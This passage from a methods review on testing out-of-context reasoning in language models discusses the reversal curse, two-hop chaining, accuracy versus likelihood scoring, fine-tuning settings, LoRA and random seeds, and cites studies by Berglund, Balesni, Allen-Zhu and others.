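To test whether a model can act on a description of a chatbot from its training data, an experimenter needs a control model trained on the same descriptions assigned to different chatbots. Swapping the descriptions keeps the training vocabulary the same, whereas deleting one could change it. The experimenter should also check that the model can recite the description when asked, and that it can do the task when the same prompt includes the description.

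A reversal test needs two controls. One tests the same facts in the order used in training, and the other asks the reversed question with the fact in the prompt. If the model fails the reversal test, the experimenter should compare the probability it gives the right name with the probability it gives names from other questions. If the model succeeds, a question that uses the same words but has a different answer will show whether it has learned more than an association. For example, a model trained on "femp are more dangerous than glon" should not answer "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than.

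If the model fails a chaining test, the experiment must include the two one-hop questions and the two-hop question with CoT. If the model succeeds, the experiment needs partial questions and a second model trained with the second facts re-paired, so that Corrany is white and another lighthouse is green. The second model should then answer "white" to the question about Ilse Varnhold. If the training data include two-hop examples that share a bridge entity with the test questions, the experiment also needs a matched conclusion that does not follow, such as the cello.

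When the model has to infer a hidden fact or rule, the experimenter should first check that it has learned the training task, for example by asking it for distances to cities that were not in the training data. The shuffled-prompt baseline takes little enough compute to include in every experiment. The experimenter should also train at least one other model on a different hidden value, as in the coin task, and keep everything else the same.

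## Measuring by accuracy or by likelihood

Comparing a trained model with a control requires a score, and the choice of score can decide whether the experimenter sees a difference. Exact match gives the share of replies that equal the expected text:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i=y_i].$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's reply to question $i$, $y_i$ is the expected answer, and the bracket counts as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens after a prompt $x$ is a sum over the tokens:

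$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The loss is this sum divided by $-T$. The logarithms are natural, so doubling a probability adds 0.69 to its logarithm.

Suppose an experimenter trains a model on the fact that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, then asks the model who directed it. Training raises the probability of her name from 0.001 to 0.05, while another name stays at 0.2. If the model always outputs its most likely name, its accuracy is zero both before and after training. But the log-probability of the right name has risen from −6.91 to −3.00, a fiftyfold gain in probability, and a further rise of 1.39 would make it as likely as the wrong name. The experimenter could also sample ten replies and count the question as correct if any of them is right, which would happen about 40% of the time after training.

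The model has therefore learned something that isn't reflected in its accuracy. But it may not have learned to reverse the fact, because her name might have become more likely after every question.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured small gains of this kind. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models and inserted passages from their Fictional Knowledge dataset, in most conditions ten times at intervals of 100 steps. They tracked the log-probability of short phrases in 1,800 test sentences. Some were copied from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some combined information from several sentences of a passage. The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then partly fell back. The jump was largest for the copies and smallest for the combinations. Chang and colleagues suggest that the gains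 build up until a fact is likely enough for the model to output it. If so, steady learning can produce a sudden rise in accuracy.

They measured each jump as the difference between the log-probability before the exposure and its highest value in the next 50 steps. The highest of 50 readings will usually exceed the starting value even if the log-probability only fluctuates at random. The average log-probability also rose right after each exposure, so random fluctuation does not explain their result, but anyone who uses this measure should also calculate it for passages the model has not seen.

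### The right name against a random one

Berglund and colleagues checked their reversal experiment for learning that accuracy might miss. For each of the 30 name-first facts, they averaged the log-probability of the right name over ten held-out prompts that gave the description. They did the same for a randomly chosen wrong name, then compared the two sets of 30 values. They repeated this for three seeds at each of four sizes of GPT-3.

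| Model size (parameters) | Right name minus random name, three runs | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −0.15, −0.43, −0.97 | 0.77, 0.47, 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.99, −0.28, −0.45 | 0.11, 0.62, 0.43 |
| 6.7 billion | −0.80, −0.56, −0.94 | 0.24, 0.32, 0.07 |
| 175 billion | −0.19, −0.70, +0.28 | 0.81, 0.66, 0.62 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true difference were zero. None of the 12 p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. A second test, which compares the whole distributions instead of the means, also found no significant difference.

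The right name scored lower than the random one in 11 of the 12 runs. The difference averaged about −0.5, which makes the right name roughly 60% as likely as the random one. If the runs were independent and either name was equally likely to score higher, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But the runs all used the same 30 facts, so if GPT-3 happens to assign a low probability to a few of the right names, they will lower the score in every run.

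The choice of random names could also explain the pattern. Berglund and colleagues drew them "from the finetuning set" but do not specify which part. If they used all three subsets, about two-thirds of the random names were ones that GPT-3 had probably learned to favour after any description. If this preference added about 0.8 to those names' log-probabilities, it would account for the whole gap. It could also hide real learning. If reversal had raised the log-probabilities of the correct names by 0.5 and the preference had raised those of the favoured random names by 1.5, the average gap would be the same. This explanation fails if the random names all came from the name-first subset.

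A better comparison keeps the name fixed and changes the description. For $n$ facts, the score for fact $i$ would be

$$s_i=\log p(y_i\mid x_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\log p(y_i\mid x_j),$$

where $y_i$ is the name and $x_j$ is a prompt with the description from fact $j$. The subtraction removes anything that makes a name likely after every description.

Berglund and colleagues made a similar comparison in a smaller experiment. They trained Llama-7B on 30 wordings of the fact about Daphne Barrington, using prompt tuning, which adjusts a few added input vectors and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Averaged over ten seeds, the loss on her name was about the same after her own description as after other people's. The choice of random names cannot have affected this result, but the experiment covers only one fact and a very limited form of training.

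### What 30 names can detect

The differences and p-values in the table give each run's standard error, which is how much the difference would typically vary with another sample of 30 names. It is about 0.6 in most runs. A run with 30 pairs has an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05 if the true difference is about 2.9 standard errors, or 1.7, which means the right name is more than five times as likely as the random one. If it were only twice as likely, a run would reach p < 0.05 about one time in five.

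Detecting a doubling 80% of the time would take about 180 facts. Adding prompts for the same 30 names would probably help less.

A p-value above 0.05 is therefore not evidence that the difference is zero. In the last run of the largest model, the 95% confidence interval for how many times as likely the model made the right name runs from about 0.4 to about 4. At the upper end, the model would have learned a good deal about the reversed fact.

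To argue that there is no meaningful difference, an experimenter should decide in advance how large an advantage would matter and check that the confidence interval excludes it. If the threshold is a doubling, the interval excludes it in roughly half of the nine runs on the smaller models and in none of the three on the largest, so the evidence for no meaningful difference is weakest for the model that seems most likely to succeed. The abstract of the reversal study says that the right answer's likelihood "will not be higher than for a random name", but the data support only the claim in its results section that there is no detectable difference.

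One of the runs on the largest model also shows why log-probabilities should be compared only within a run. Its averages were −19.49 for the right names and −18.79 for the random ones, while those in every other run were between about −9 and −11.5. Something about that run made all the names far less likely, so comparing its right names with another run's random names would show a large difference unrelated to reversal.

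### Loss on right and shuffled answers

Balesni and colleagues used shuffled answers as the baseline in their two-hop experiments. They calculated the loss on the right answers, then reassigned the answers to the questions at random and calculated it again. The advantage is

$$A=L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{right}},$$

which is positive if the model finds the right answers more likely than the shuffled ones. Both losses use the same set of cities, so a city that the model favours everywhere does not create an advantage. (With loss, lower is better, so the phrase "above chance" can be confusing. Balesni and colleagues use it in one place to mean better than chance.)

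When the two invented facts came from separate documents, the two losses were almost identical throughout training for both Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. This is stronger evidence of failure than zero accuracy alone, because it is also evidence against the sort of partial learning in the Barrington example.

When the facts were in the same document as ten distracting chains, Llama's accuracy was at chance but its loss was better than chance. Balesni and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned some two-hop reasoning.

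Association within the document could also explain this advantage, if the same 11 chains always appear together. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 243 cities in the test would have a loss of 5.49, while one that spread it evenly over the 11 in Russ's document would have a loss of 2.40. The second model would have an advantage of about 3.1 without any two-hop reasoning. It would also guess right about 9% of the time, but a weaker preference for the 11 cities could lower the loss without much affecting accuracy. A fairer baseline would compare the right city only with the other ten from the same document.

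### What an average over tasks can hide

An average across tasks can be misleading, whether it measures accuracy or likelihood. In the chatbot study by Berglund and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 model's average of 37% combines a score of 100% for Quokka's memorized phrase with 0% for replying in German. The averages below are calculated from the published scores for each task, which are rounded, so some differ slightly from the reported averages.

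| Model | Memorized phrase | German | All seven tasks | Without the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 100% | 0% | 36% | 25% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 90% | 0% | 29% | 18% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 80% | 0% | 13% | 2% |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 60% | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 98% | 0% | 23% | 11% |
| LLaMA-7B | 76% | 9% | 22% | 13% |

Without the phrase task, the two smallest GPT-3 models fall to 2%, the same score as the largest model before fine-tuning. Their apparent success came almost entirely from repeating one sentence. Berglund and colleagues also found that accuracy improved with size in both model families. This still holds for GPT-3 without the phrase task, but the larger LLaMA model scores slightly below the smaller one. That two-point gap is probably noise, given only three seeds, but the LLaMA results are no longer evidence that accuracy improves with size.

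Even the average of 25% describes the largest model poorly. It scored 70% on antonyms, 60% on calling codes, 10% on extracting names, 10% on sentiment, and zero on the other two tasks. The score for calling codes is good evidence of out-of-context reasoning, because a model is unlikely to reply to a country's name with the right code by chance. The sentiment score is not good evidence, because each poem fragment was either positive or negative, so a model that named a sentiment in a fifth of its replies and picked at random would also score 10%.

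Likelihood is harder to apply to a task like replying in German, which has many acceptable answers. Researchers can instead sample many replies and count the successes. In the reward experiment, one chatbot was described as speaking Spanish but had no demonstrations. While the researchers were rewarding Pangolin for replying in German, this chatbot's rate of Spanish replies rose from 0.01% to 0.15%. A test with 100 questions would probably have found no Spanish replies either time.

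### Long answers and partial credit

Exact match is stricter for longer answers. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each token right, it will reproduce a two-token name 90% of the time and a 15-token description 46% of the time. When Berglund and colleagues repeated the reversal experiment with more facts and more varied wording, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9% at producing names in the trained order but 9.8% at producing descriptions. They suggest that the variety made an exact match harder, so the model may have learned the facts despite the low score.

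Answer length also affects likelihood. A total log-probability penalizes long answers, while an average over tokens can favor them. Once a model has produced "Daphne", the rest of the name may be easy to predict because training always presented its parts in that order, so the first token carries most of the information in a reversal test. If a name has four tokens and the last three are nearly certain, doubling the probability of the first raises the total log-probability by 0.69 but lowers the average loss per token by only 0.17. Reporting the first token separately avoids this dilution, as long as no other candidate starts with the same token.

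Partial credit is less strict than exact match, but it lets a model score higher without knowing the answer. The code page for Lin and colleagues' study of the reversal curse, *thinking bias*, lists exact match as the measure for multiple-choice questions and ROUGE-1 recall, which counts shared words in any order, for open ones. If the expected answer is "the composer of Abyssal Melodies" and the model replies "the director of A Journey Through Time", it scores 40% because "the" and "of" are two of the five expected words. This might explain why the models in that study scored 5 to 11% when they failed to produce a description, but only 0 to 4% when they failed to produce a name.

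Mean rank, which Feng and colleagues used for their two-hop tests, is another compromise. It improves when the right answer moves up the list of candidates, even if it does not reach the top, but it ignores how close the candidates are in likelihood. It can also vary a lot between runs. Qwen-2's mean rank of 4.55 on Huang and colleagues' scrambled pairs had a standard error of 2.33 over three seeds, which is too large to tell whether the model did better or worse than random guessing.

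### Models as graders

A language model used as a grader can accept answers that differ from the expected text only in wording. To grade answers to their questions about real facts, Balesni and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the expected answer and the tested model's reply, and asked whether the reply contained the expected content. They told it to treat the expected answer as true even if it seemed wrong. That instruction is essential for invented facts, because a grader might otherwise reject correct answers about them. But a grader asked whether a reply contains the expected answer may accept one that lists several candidates, so the tested model should have to give a single answer.

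In the chatbot study, Berglund and colleagues used ChatGPT to grade Albatross's deliberately incorrect answers. ChatGPT gave credit for any relevant answer that was factually wrong, so a model could earn credit by not knowing the right one. On yes-or-no questions, a model that answered at random would score 50%. But models trained on rewordings and demonstrations scored 0 or 1% on this task, so ignorance did not inflate their results.

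The grading may have mattered more in the first experiment, where Berglund and colleagues said scoring noise in one task caused the rise from 2% to 6%. If that task accounted for the whole rise, its score must have increased by about 28 points, and noise that large could hide a real effect or be mistaken for one.

An experimenter can estimate a grader's false positive rate by pairing real replies with expected answers from other questions. If the grader accepts 3% of these mismatched pairs, a score of 5% is weak evidence that the model can answer any of the questions. A person should also grade a sample of replies without knowing which model produced them.

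### When likelihood misleads

A name can become more likely after every question, as could happen in the Barrington example. Berglund and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues that estimated how much individual training examples affect a model's output. Examples with the two items in reverse order seemed to help only by making the answer more likely in general. A comparison with the untrained model would count this gain as learning, but the fixed-name score $s_i$ would not.

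Familiarity can also distort comparisons between kinds of fact. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) compares how nearly linear a model's knowledge of a relation is before fine-tuning with how well the model generalizes on that relation afterwards. The two measures correlate at 0.87 to 0.92 in 11 models. Subjects that appear often in pretraining text could raise both, so the study controls for subject frequency, how well the model recalls the relation, and how many subjects and answers the relation has. Experiments that combine invented facts with real ones need similar controls, since the real subjects may differ greatly in how often they appear in pretraining text.

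Likelihood and accuracy can move in opposite directions. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding related but false statements to a prompt can make the right answer more likely. Yet such statements cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of questions from 79.4% to 22.4%. This can happen if the wrong answers gain even more probability.

Averaging log-probabilities can have the same effect. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 on one question but falls from 0.6 to 0.3 on another, where a wrong answer becomes more likely. The average log-probability rises by almost 2, but accuracy drops from one right answer out of two to none. Looking at the change for each question would reveal this.

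Common word patterns can also raise the probability of a conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues point out that training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" might make "All X include Z" more likely purely by association. Replacing "all" with "some" is a useful control because the conclusion no longer follows. If training on the two "some" statements raises the probability of "Some X include Z" by as much, the gain in the original test is not evidence of logical inference.

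## Learning rate, epochs, fine-tuning method and seeds

Accuracy and likelihood describe one trained model, and training on the same documents with another learning rate or seed can produce a quite different model. Recall often changes little, because a model can memorize a few hundred sentences under many settings, but inference is less robust. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* uses the word "inert" for facts that a model can recall but cannot generalize from in a given task. Training settings can make a fact inert. Feng and colleagues taught OLMo-7B new facts at different learning rates, and it could chain the facts at only some of the rates that let it learn them.

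### What the settings control

Batch size is the number of documents a model processes before each update to its parameters. With $N$ documents, $E$ epochs and batch size $B$, training makes $U = EN/B$ updates. In the simplest method, each update changes the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L_i$ is the loss on document $i$. Most of the experiments use Adam, a method that rescales the gradients so that a parameter rarely moves much more than $\eta$ in one update. The product $\eta U$ is therefore a rough ceiling on how far training can move each parameter.

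If the learning rate is too low, the model doesn't learn the facts, which shows in its answers to the one-hop questions. A rate that is too high is harder to notice, because large updates may fit the training sentences while damaging the abilities from pretraining that the model needs to use such facts. The model would then complete "Ilse Varnhold keeps the" correctly but fail at everything else.

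With a batch size of one, an update can fit the exact words of a single sentence. A large batch favours changes that help with many documents at once, so the model may learn what their rewordings have in common. However, a large batch also means fewer updates per epoch.

Extra epochs repeat the same wordings, which encourages word-for-word memorization. GPT-3 did better after one epoch of copied chatbot descriptions than after five. But more epochs can also help. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found that OpenAI's models had memorized their training questions after 10 to 20 epochs but kept improving on modified questions until epoch 30, so stopping as soon as recall was perfect would have missed the later improvement.

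### What the main studies used

The numbers of updates below follow from the other settings and the size of each dataset.

| Experiment | Model | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, invented celebrities | GPT-3 350M | 0.2 × pretraining rate | 16 | 10 | 2,250 |
| Chatbots, reworded descriptions | GPT-3 | 0.4 × pretraining rate | 8 | 1 | about 390 |
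| Chatbots, reworded descriptions | LLaMA-1 | 0.00001 | 512 or 1,024 | 1 | 3 to 7 |
| Two-hop, both facts invented | Llama 3 8B | 0.00001 | 16 | 1 | about 4,290 |
| Two-hop, both facts invented | GPT-4o | 6 × undisclosed rate | 45 | 1 | about 1,520 |
| Two-hop, one fact invented | Llama 3 8B | 0.00000075 | 4 | 20 | about 100 |

Berglund and colleagues tested the widest range of settings in their reversal study. They trained the smallest GPT-3 model with four learning-rate multipliers (0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4) and five batch sizes (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16). Accuracy in the reverse direction was near zero for all 20 combinations. They then fine-tuned Llama-7B with three batch sizes and four learning rates, the highest 20 times the lowest, and again found no reversal. A slightly wrong learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the failure in these two models.

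The evidence is weaker for the larger GPT-3 models. They were all fine-tuned with the learning-rate multiplier and batch size that had worked best on the smallest model, which has one five-hundredth as many parameters as the largest. Since reversal failed at every setting, "best" presumably meant best at recalling facts in the trained order. If Feng and colleagues' result applies here, such recall is a poor guide to inference. The multiplier is relative to each model's own pretraining rate, which may partly adjust for size. Even so, one of the largest model's runs had unusually low log-probabilities, which could be a sign of unstable training.

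Enlarging the dataset from about 3,000 documents to 40,000 was also a limited test, because it was a single run of the smallest model. Berglund and colleagues tested the reversed instructions more thoroughly. They swept three batch sizes and four learning rates on three sizes of Llama-1, then trained each size for 20 epochs with five seeds. Accuracy fluctuated between 0 and 7% without settling, so there was no sign that longer training would have worked.

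In the chatbot study, Berglund and colleagues reused GPT-3 settings that had worked on a simpler version of the task and did not tune them further, so the scores may underestimate what the models could do. The LLaMA settings are more worrying because one epoch over the 3,150 training documents gives at most seven updates at the stated batch size, against about 390 for GPT-3. If those figures are right, the study can't fairly compare the two families. The batch size also depended on the number of processors, so the two LLaMA models may have had different numbers of updates, which would confound the effect of model size.

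Berglund and colleagues varied how much unrelated text they mixed with the chatbot documents. Accuracy fell slightly when ordinary web text made up 35% of the training data, and the drop was still modest at 80%, so the result does not depend on training almost exclusively on the chatbot documents.

The two-hop experiments have the largest difference in settings. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on fully invented chains with a learning rate 13 times as high as in the semi-synthetic design, and for about 43 times as many updates. The maximum distance each parameter could move was therefore about 570 times as large. There were good reasons for the difference, since the fully invented design had 1,386 one-hop facts to teach and the semi-synthetic design had only about 20 per dataset. But the heavier training is also an obvious possible reason the model could not chain the fully invented facts.

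Balesni and colleagues ruled this out in preliminary tests, but a repeat of the comparison should still run each design with both sets of settings and report one-hop and two-hop accuracy for all four combinations. The runs would need to have the same number of updates, rather than the same number of epochs, because one epoch of 20 facts at a batch size of 4 is only five updates.

### Full fine-tuning, adapters and prompt tuning

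Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices, called adapters. As *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) explains, LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W+\gamma AB,$$

where $A$ has $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. The number $r$, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

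LoRA could hurt out-of-context reasoning, because a low rank may leave too little capacity for many unrelated facts, or help it, by preserving what the model needs to use those facts. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that models stay closer to their pretrained knowledge after LoRA than after full fine-tuning. But in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, as it learned more new facts through LoRA.

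Comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning have had mixed results. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on GPT-3 with ranks of only 1 to 8. But on Llama-2-7B, ranks of 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning. A rank of 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining, which is closer to how many experimenters teach facts. The review also notes that some reports of equal performance used the same data to choose a model and to score it, and rarely tested whether differences were significant.

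Two fine-tuning methods can also give similar results on average but disagree on individual results. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on how training in one task or language affects others. The average difference was 0.04 percentage points, but the methods agreed on whether an effect was positive or negative in only about 67% of cases. Studies of out-of-context reasoning often depend on whether one particular effect exists, and a close match on average is little reassurance that the two methods would agree on that effect.

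For facts, the most direct comparison comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who tried both methods on models pretrained on one unvaried biography per person. Neither method, at any setting they tried, enabled the models to reliably answer questions about people left out of the fine-tuning, so changing the method did not make up for the lack of variety in pretraining.

The other comparisons mostly concern classification, code, mathematics and transfer between languages. To test whether LoRA affects chaining, an experimenter could teach the lighthouse facts with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at several ranks, then compare two-hop accuracy among models with equal one-hop accuracy. Each method would need its own sweep of learning rates. Both reviews report that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate, so a failure with LoRA at a single rate is especially weak evidence.

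Prompt tuning, which trains only a few added input vectors, changes even less. In the reversal study, Berglund and colleagues started these vectors from variations of the sentence about Daphne Barrington, so the model had something close to the fact in its prompt before training began. The experiment is therefore a doubtful test of knowledge stored in parameters. There was also only one name to learn, so the vectors could have produced the same result by making "Daphne Barrington" likely after every description.

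### Fine-tuning through a company's service

Experimenters can fine-tune many proprietary models only through the developer's service. When Wu and colleagues tested these services in 2024, OpenAI let users set the learning-rate multiplier, batch size and number of epochs, but did not say whether it used LoRA. Google also let users set the adapter size.

In one dataset, Wu and colleagues describe 25 invented people with random names such as Falekefud Rabajevu, giving each person's weight, height, age, occupation, favourite colour and city. They trained five models on 150 questions about these facts, with a batch size of 1 and the default learning rate. They then asked reworded questions and questions that required using a fact, such as whether someone weighs over 150 pounds.

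| Model | Trained questions | Reworded questions | Using one fact, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 89% | 38% → 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% | 35% | 63% → 54% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% | 57% → 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 2% | 54% → 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | 1% | 61% → 59% |

GPT-4o recalled most of the facts but could rarely answer when the question changed, while the smaller GPT-4o mini usually could. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models memorize new information more easily. The fine-tuning service may instead have used different training methods or base learning rates for the two models, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

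In the two-hop study, GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-4o mini at answering with CoT. Balesni and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o learned the facts in a less usable form through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. If so, the lower score is weak evidence about GPT-4o's reasoning, and comparing model sizes through such a service could make larger models look worse for reasons unrelated to size.

The Gemini results in *FineTuneBench* need similar caution. Both models failed to memorize the facts, often replying that no such person existed, but Wu and colleagues tried other learning rates and batch sizes only on a small scale. Lampinen and colleagues taught Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts by fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues dispute that teaching a model facts is inherently different from teaching it a style or task. The failure in *FineTuneBench* is therefore more likely to reflect the service's default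 settings than a limit of the models.

They also reported each model's best score from any number of epochs, which favours the trained models. If a model guessing on 150 questions is right 40% of the time on average, the best of four independent attempts would average about 44%. The largest gain on questions that required using one fact was 7 points, so choosing the best score could account for more than half of it.

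### How much results vary by luck

Changing the fine-tuning seed usually changes the order of the documents, and sometimes the starting values of added parameters. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested five seeds on standard language tasks. The standard deviation in accuracy was as high as about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.2), and no seed was consistently best. With that much variation, a difference such as 6% versus 9% could come from the seed alone.

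Pretraining seeds may matter more. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their starting parameters and the order of the data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines connecting cities. The fine-tuning examples never combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test did.

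The final pretraining losses were within a 5% band, but test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. On new examples like those in the fine-tuning data, the median model scored 89%, and models that failed the test often scored as high as those that passed. An experimenter who used this score to choose a model could easily have picked one that did poorly on the test.

Of the 278 models, 216 did no better on the test than Yang and Park would expect from a model that had not generalized, and only 15 scored 30% or more. Someone who had pretrained only three models would have had a 47% chance that all three failed to beat that baseline, and a 15% chance of getting at least one that scored 30% or more.

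More fine-tuning seeds would not have solved this. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, and the seed made a large difference only for models near the borderline. The others were consistently good or consistently bad. Across all 278 models, those whose parameters changed most during fine-tuning tended to generalize worse (a correlation of −0.40). This fits the concern about heavy training but does not prove that the larger changes caused the failures.

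They found a smaller spread in real language models. Pythia, a family of open models, includes ten pretraining runs at each of several sizes. Yang and Park taught these models facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked two-hop questions about people for whom the training data gave only the separate facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for models with 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% for those with 410 million. Guessing may account for some of the correct answers if there were few countries. Chaining may also have been easier than in the test with Russ and Hay if several people shared each city.

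Llama 3 8B comes from a single pretraining run. Fine-tuning it with three seeds, or even 30, shows how reliably that model fails to chain invented facts, but not whether a model from another run of the same pretraining would also fail. Testing other model families helps, although they also differ in data and design.

### Choosing settings and reporting them

Choosing the settings with the best test score is reasonable when the aim is to show that a model can do something. Feng and colleagues report choosing the learning rate this way. They also started from a version of OLMo saved before the last stage of pretraining, because that stage might interfere with fine-tuning. Such results show what is possible under good conditions but don't show what ordinary training produces.

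Selection can also affect the data. When Berglund and colleagues repeated the chatbot experiment with other tasks, they chose the two auxiliary tasks whose demonstrations raised out-of-context accuracy the most. Accuracy again improved with model size, but it was probably higher than it would have been with two tasks picked at random.

For the lighthouse test, the experimenter could set aside five keepers for tuning and try, for example, five learning rates at two batch sizes. They should choose the setting with the highest two-hop score on those five keepers, not the highest one-hop score. They would then train new models at that setting with at least ten seeds and test them on the remaining keepers. If every setting fails, they could run the same sweep on a semi-synthetic chain, which models can sometimes complete, to check whether the training method works at all.

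Three seeds can mislead even when the settings are right. Suppose three models score 21%, 24% and 45% on the two-hop questions, where chance is 20%. The mean is 30% and the standard error is 7.5 points, so an error bar of one standard error would not reach chance. But with only three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side of the mean, from below zero to 62%. The mean also describes the runs poorly, since two look like guessing and the third may have learned to chain. Three seeds can also miss a real effect. If 30% of runs learn to chain, all three will fail about a third of the time.

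A report of such an experiment should therefore include:

- the learning rate and how it changes during training, the batch size, the epochs, the number of updates, and how often the model sees each fact
- whether training updates all the parameters, and if it uses LoRA, the rank and the matrices it applies to
- every setting tried, with its one-hop and two-hop scores, and the score used to choose among them
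- the result of every run, and whether the seeds vary the fine-tuning, the pretraining or the choice of facts
- for a company's service, the exact model version, the date, all the settings it offers, and what the company does not disclose about its method

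## Models trained from scratch on synthetic text

Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on far more text than any experimenter has fully checked. Some researchers avoid this by training a small model from random parameters, using only text they generated. They then know every fact in the training data, how often and in what order the facts appeared, and which ones appeared together. But the model learns only from that text, so it cannot follow instructions it was not trained on, and in some experiments the text contains no ordinary sentences.

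### How a small model acquires facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people. The biographies always put the person's name and the type of attribute before the attribute itself, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", so the loss on "Shanghai" measures what the model knows about Zhu without the need to ask it a question. To rule out memorized sentences, they tested each person's facts with templates not used for that person in training.

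They compared this loss with that of an ideal model that knows how common each answer is but nothing about individuals:

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of people with answer $a$. For five equally common lighthouse colours, $H$ is 1.61. A lower loss would mean that the model had learned something about particular keepers.

The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each answer was, then plateaued at the baseline, and then began to learn about individuals. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with the attention patterns of a model that had finished this phase, the plateau disappeared. An experimenter who stopped training during the plateau could easily conclude that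 the model could not learn the facts.

Showing the model some people more often than others shortened the plateau but slowed learning about those shown less often. Training on a small group first and then on everyone gave better results than showing everyone equally often throughout.

Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned the trained model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, it had lost much of its knowledge of the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped it recover but did not prevent the initial loss. Fine-tuning on some of the original people did not cause this loss, so it came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning in general.

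### Simple questions about stored facts

In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models can use facts that they recall almost perfectly. They started with a model trained on five varied and shuffled biographies of each of 100,000 people. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on questions about up to half of the people and tested it on the other half. Some questions were about birth months, and others used an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 for each of 100 university majors. To test chain of thought, they trained other copies of the model on examples, half of which had the model write down the relevant month or major before answering.

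| Question | People in fine-tuning | Baseline | Without CoT | With CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 2,500 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 77.8% |
| Was this person born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people was born in a later month? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
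| Which of two people has the luckier major? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is one major than the other? | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The CoT scores show that the fine-tuning examples were enough to teach the rule. The model had difficulty applying the rule to a fact it had not written down. Training with CoT did little to help it answer directly.

The model improved steadily on even and odd months, although Allen-Zhu and Li describe the results as a failure at even the simplest tasks. If the model guesses whenever it cannot work out the answer, an accuracy of $a$ means that it works out the answer in a fraction $2a-1$ of cases. That fraction rises from 21% with 2,500 people to 52% with 10,000 and 91% with 50,000. The model therefore needed tens of thousands of examples to learn a rule about 12 months. With 100 majors to compare, it stayed close to chance even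 in a larger experiment with 2.5 million examples.

The form of the question also mattered. Some models could give a full birth date, such as October 2, 1996, but did poorly when asked only for the year. In the training text, the year always came after the month and day, so testing only for the year would have underestimated what these models had learned.

### Chaining long after memorization

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used training data that barely resembled language. The data described 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts linking it to randomly chosen other entities. Every entity and relation was a single token. A basic fact consisted of an entity, a relation and another entity, and a two-hop fact consisted of an entity, two relations and the final answer.

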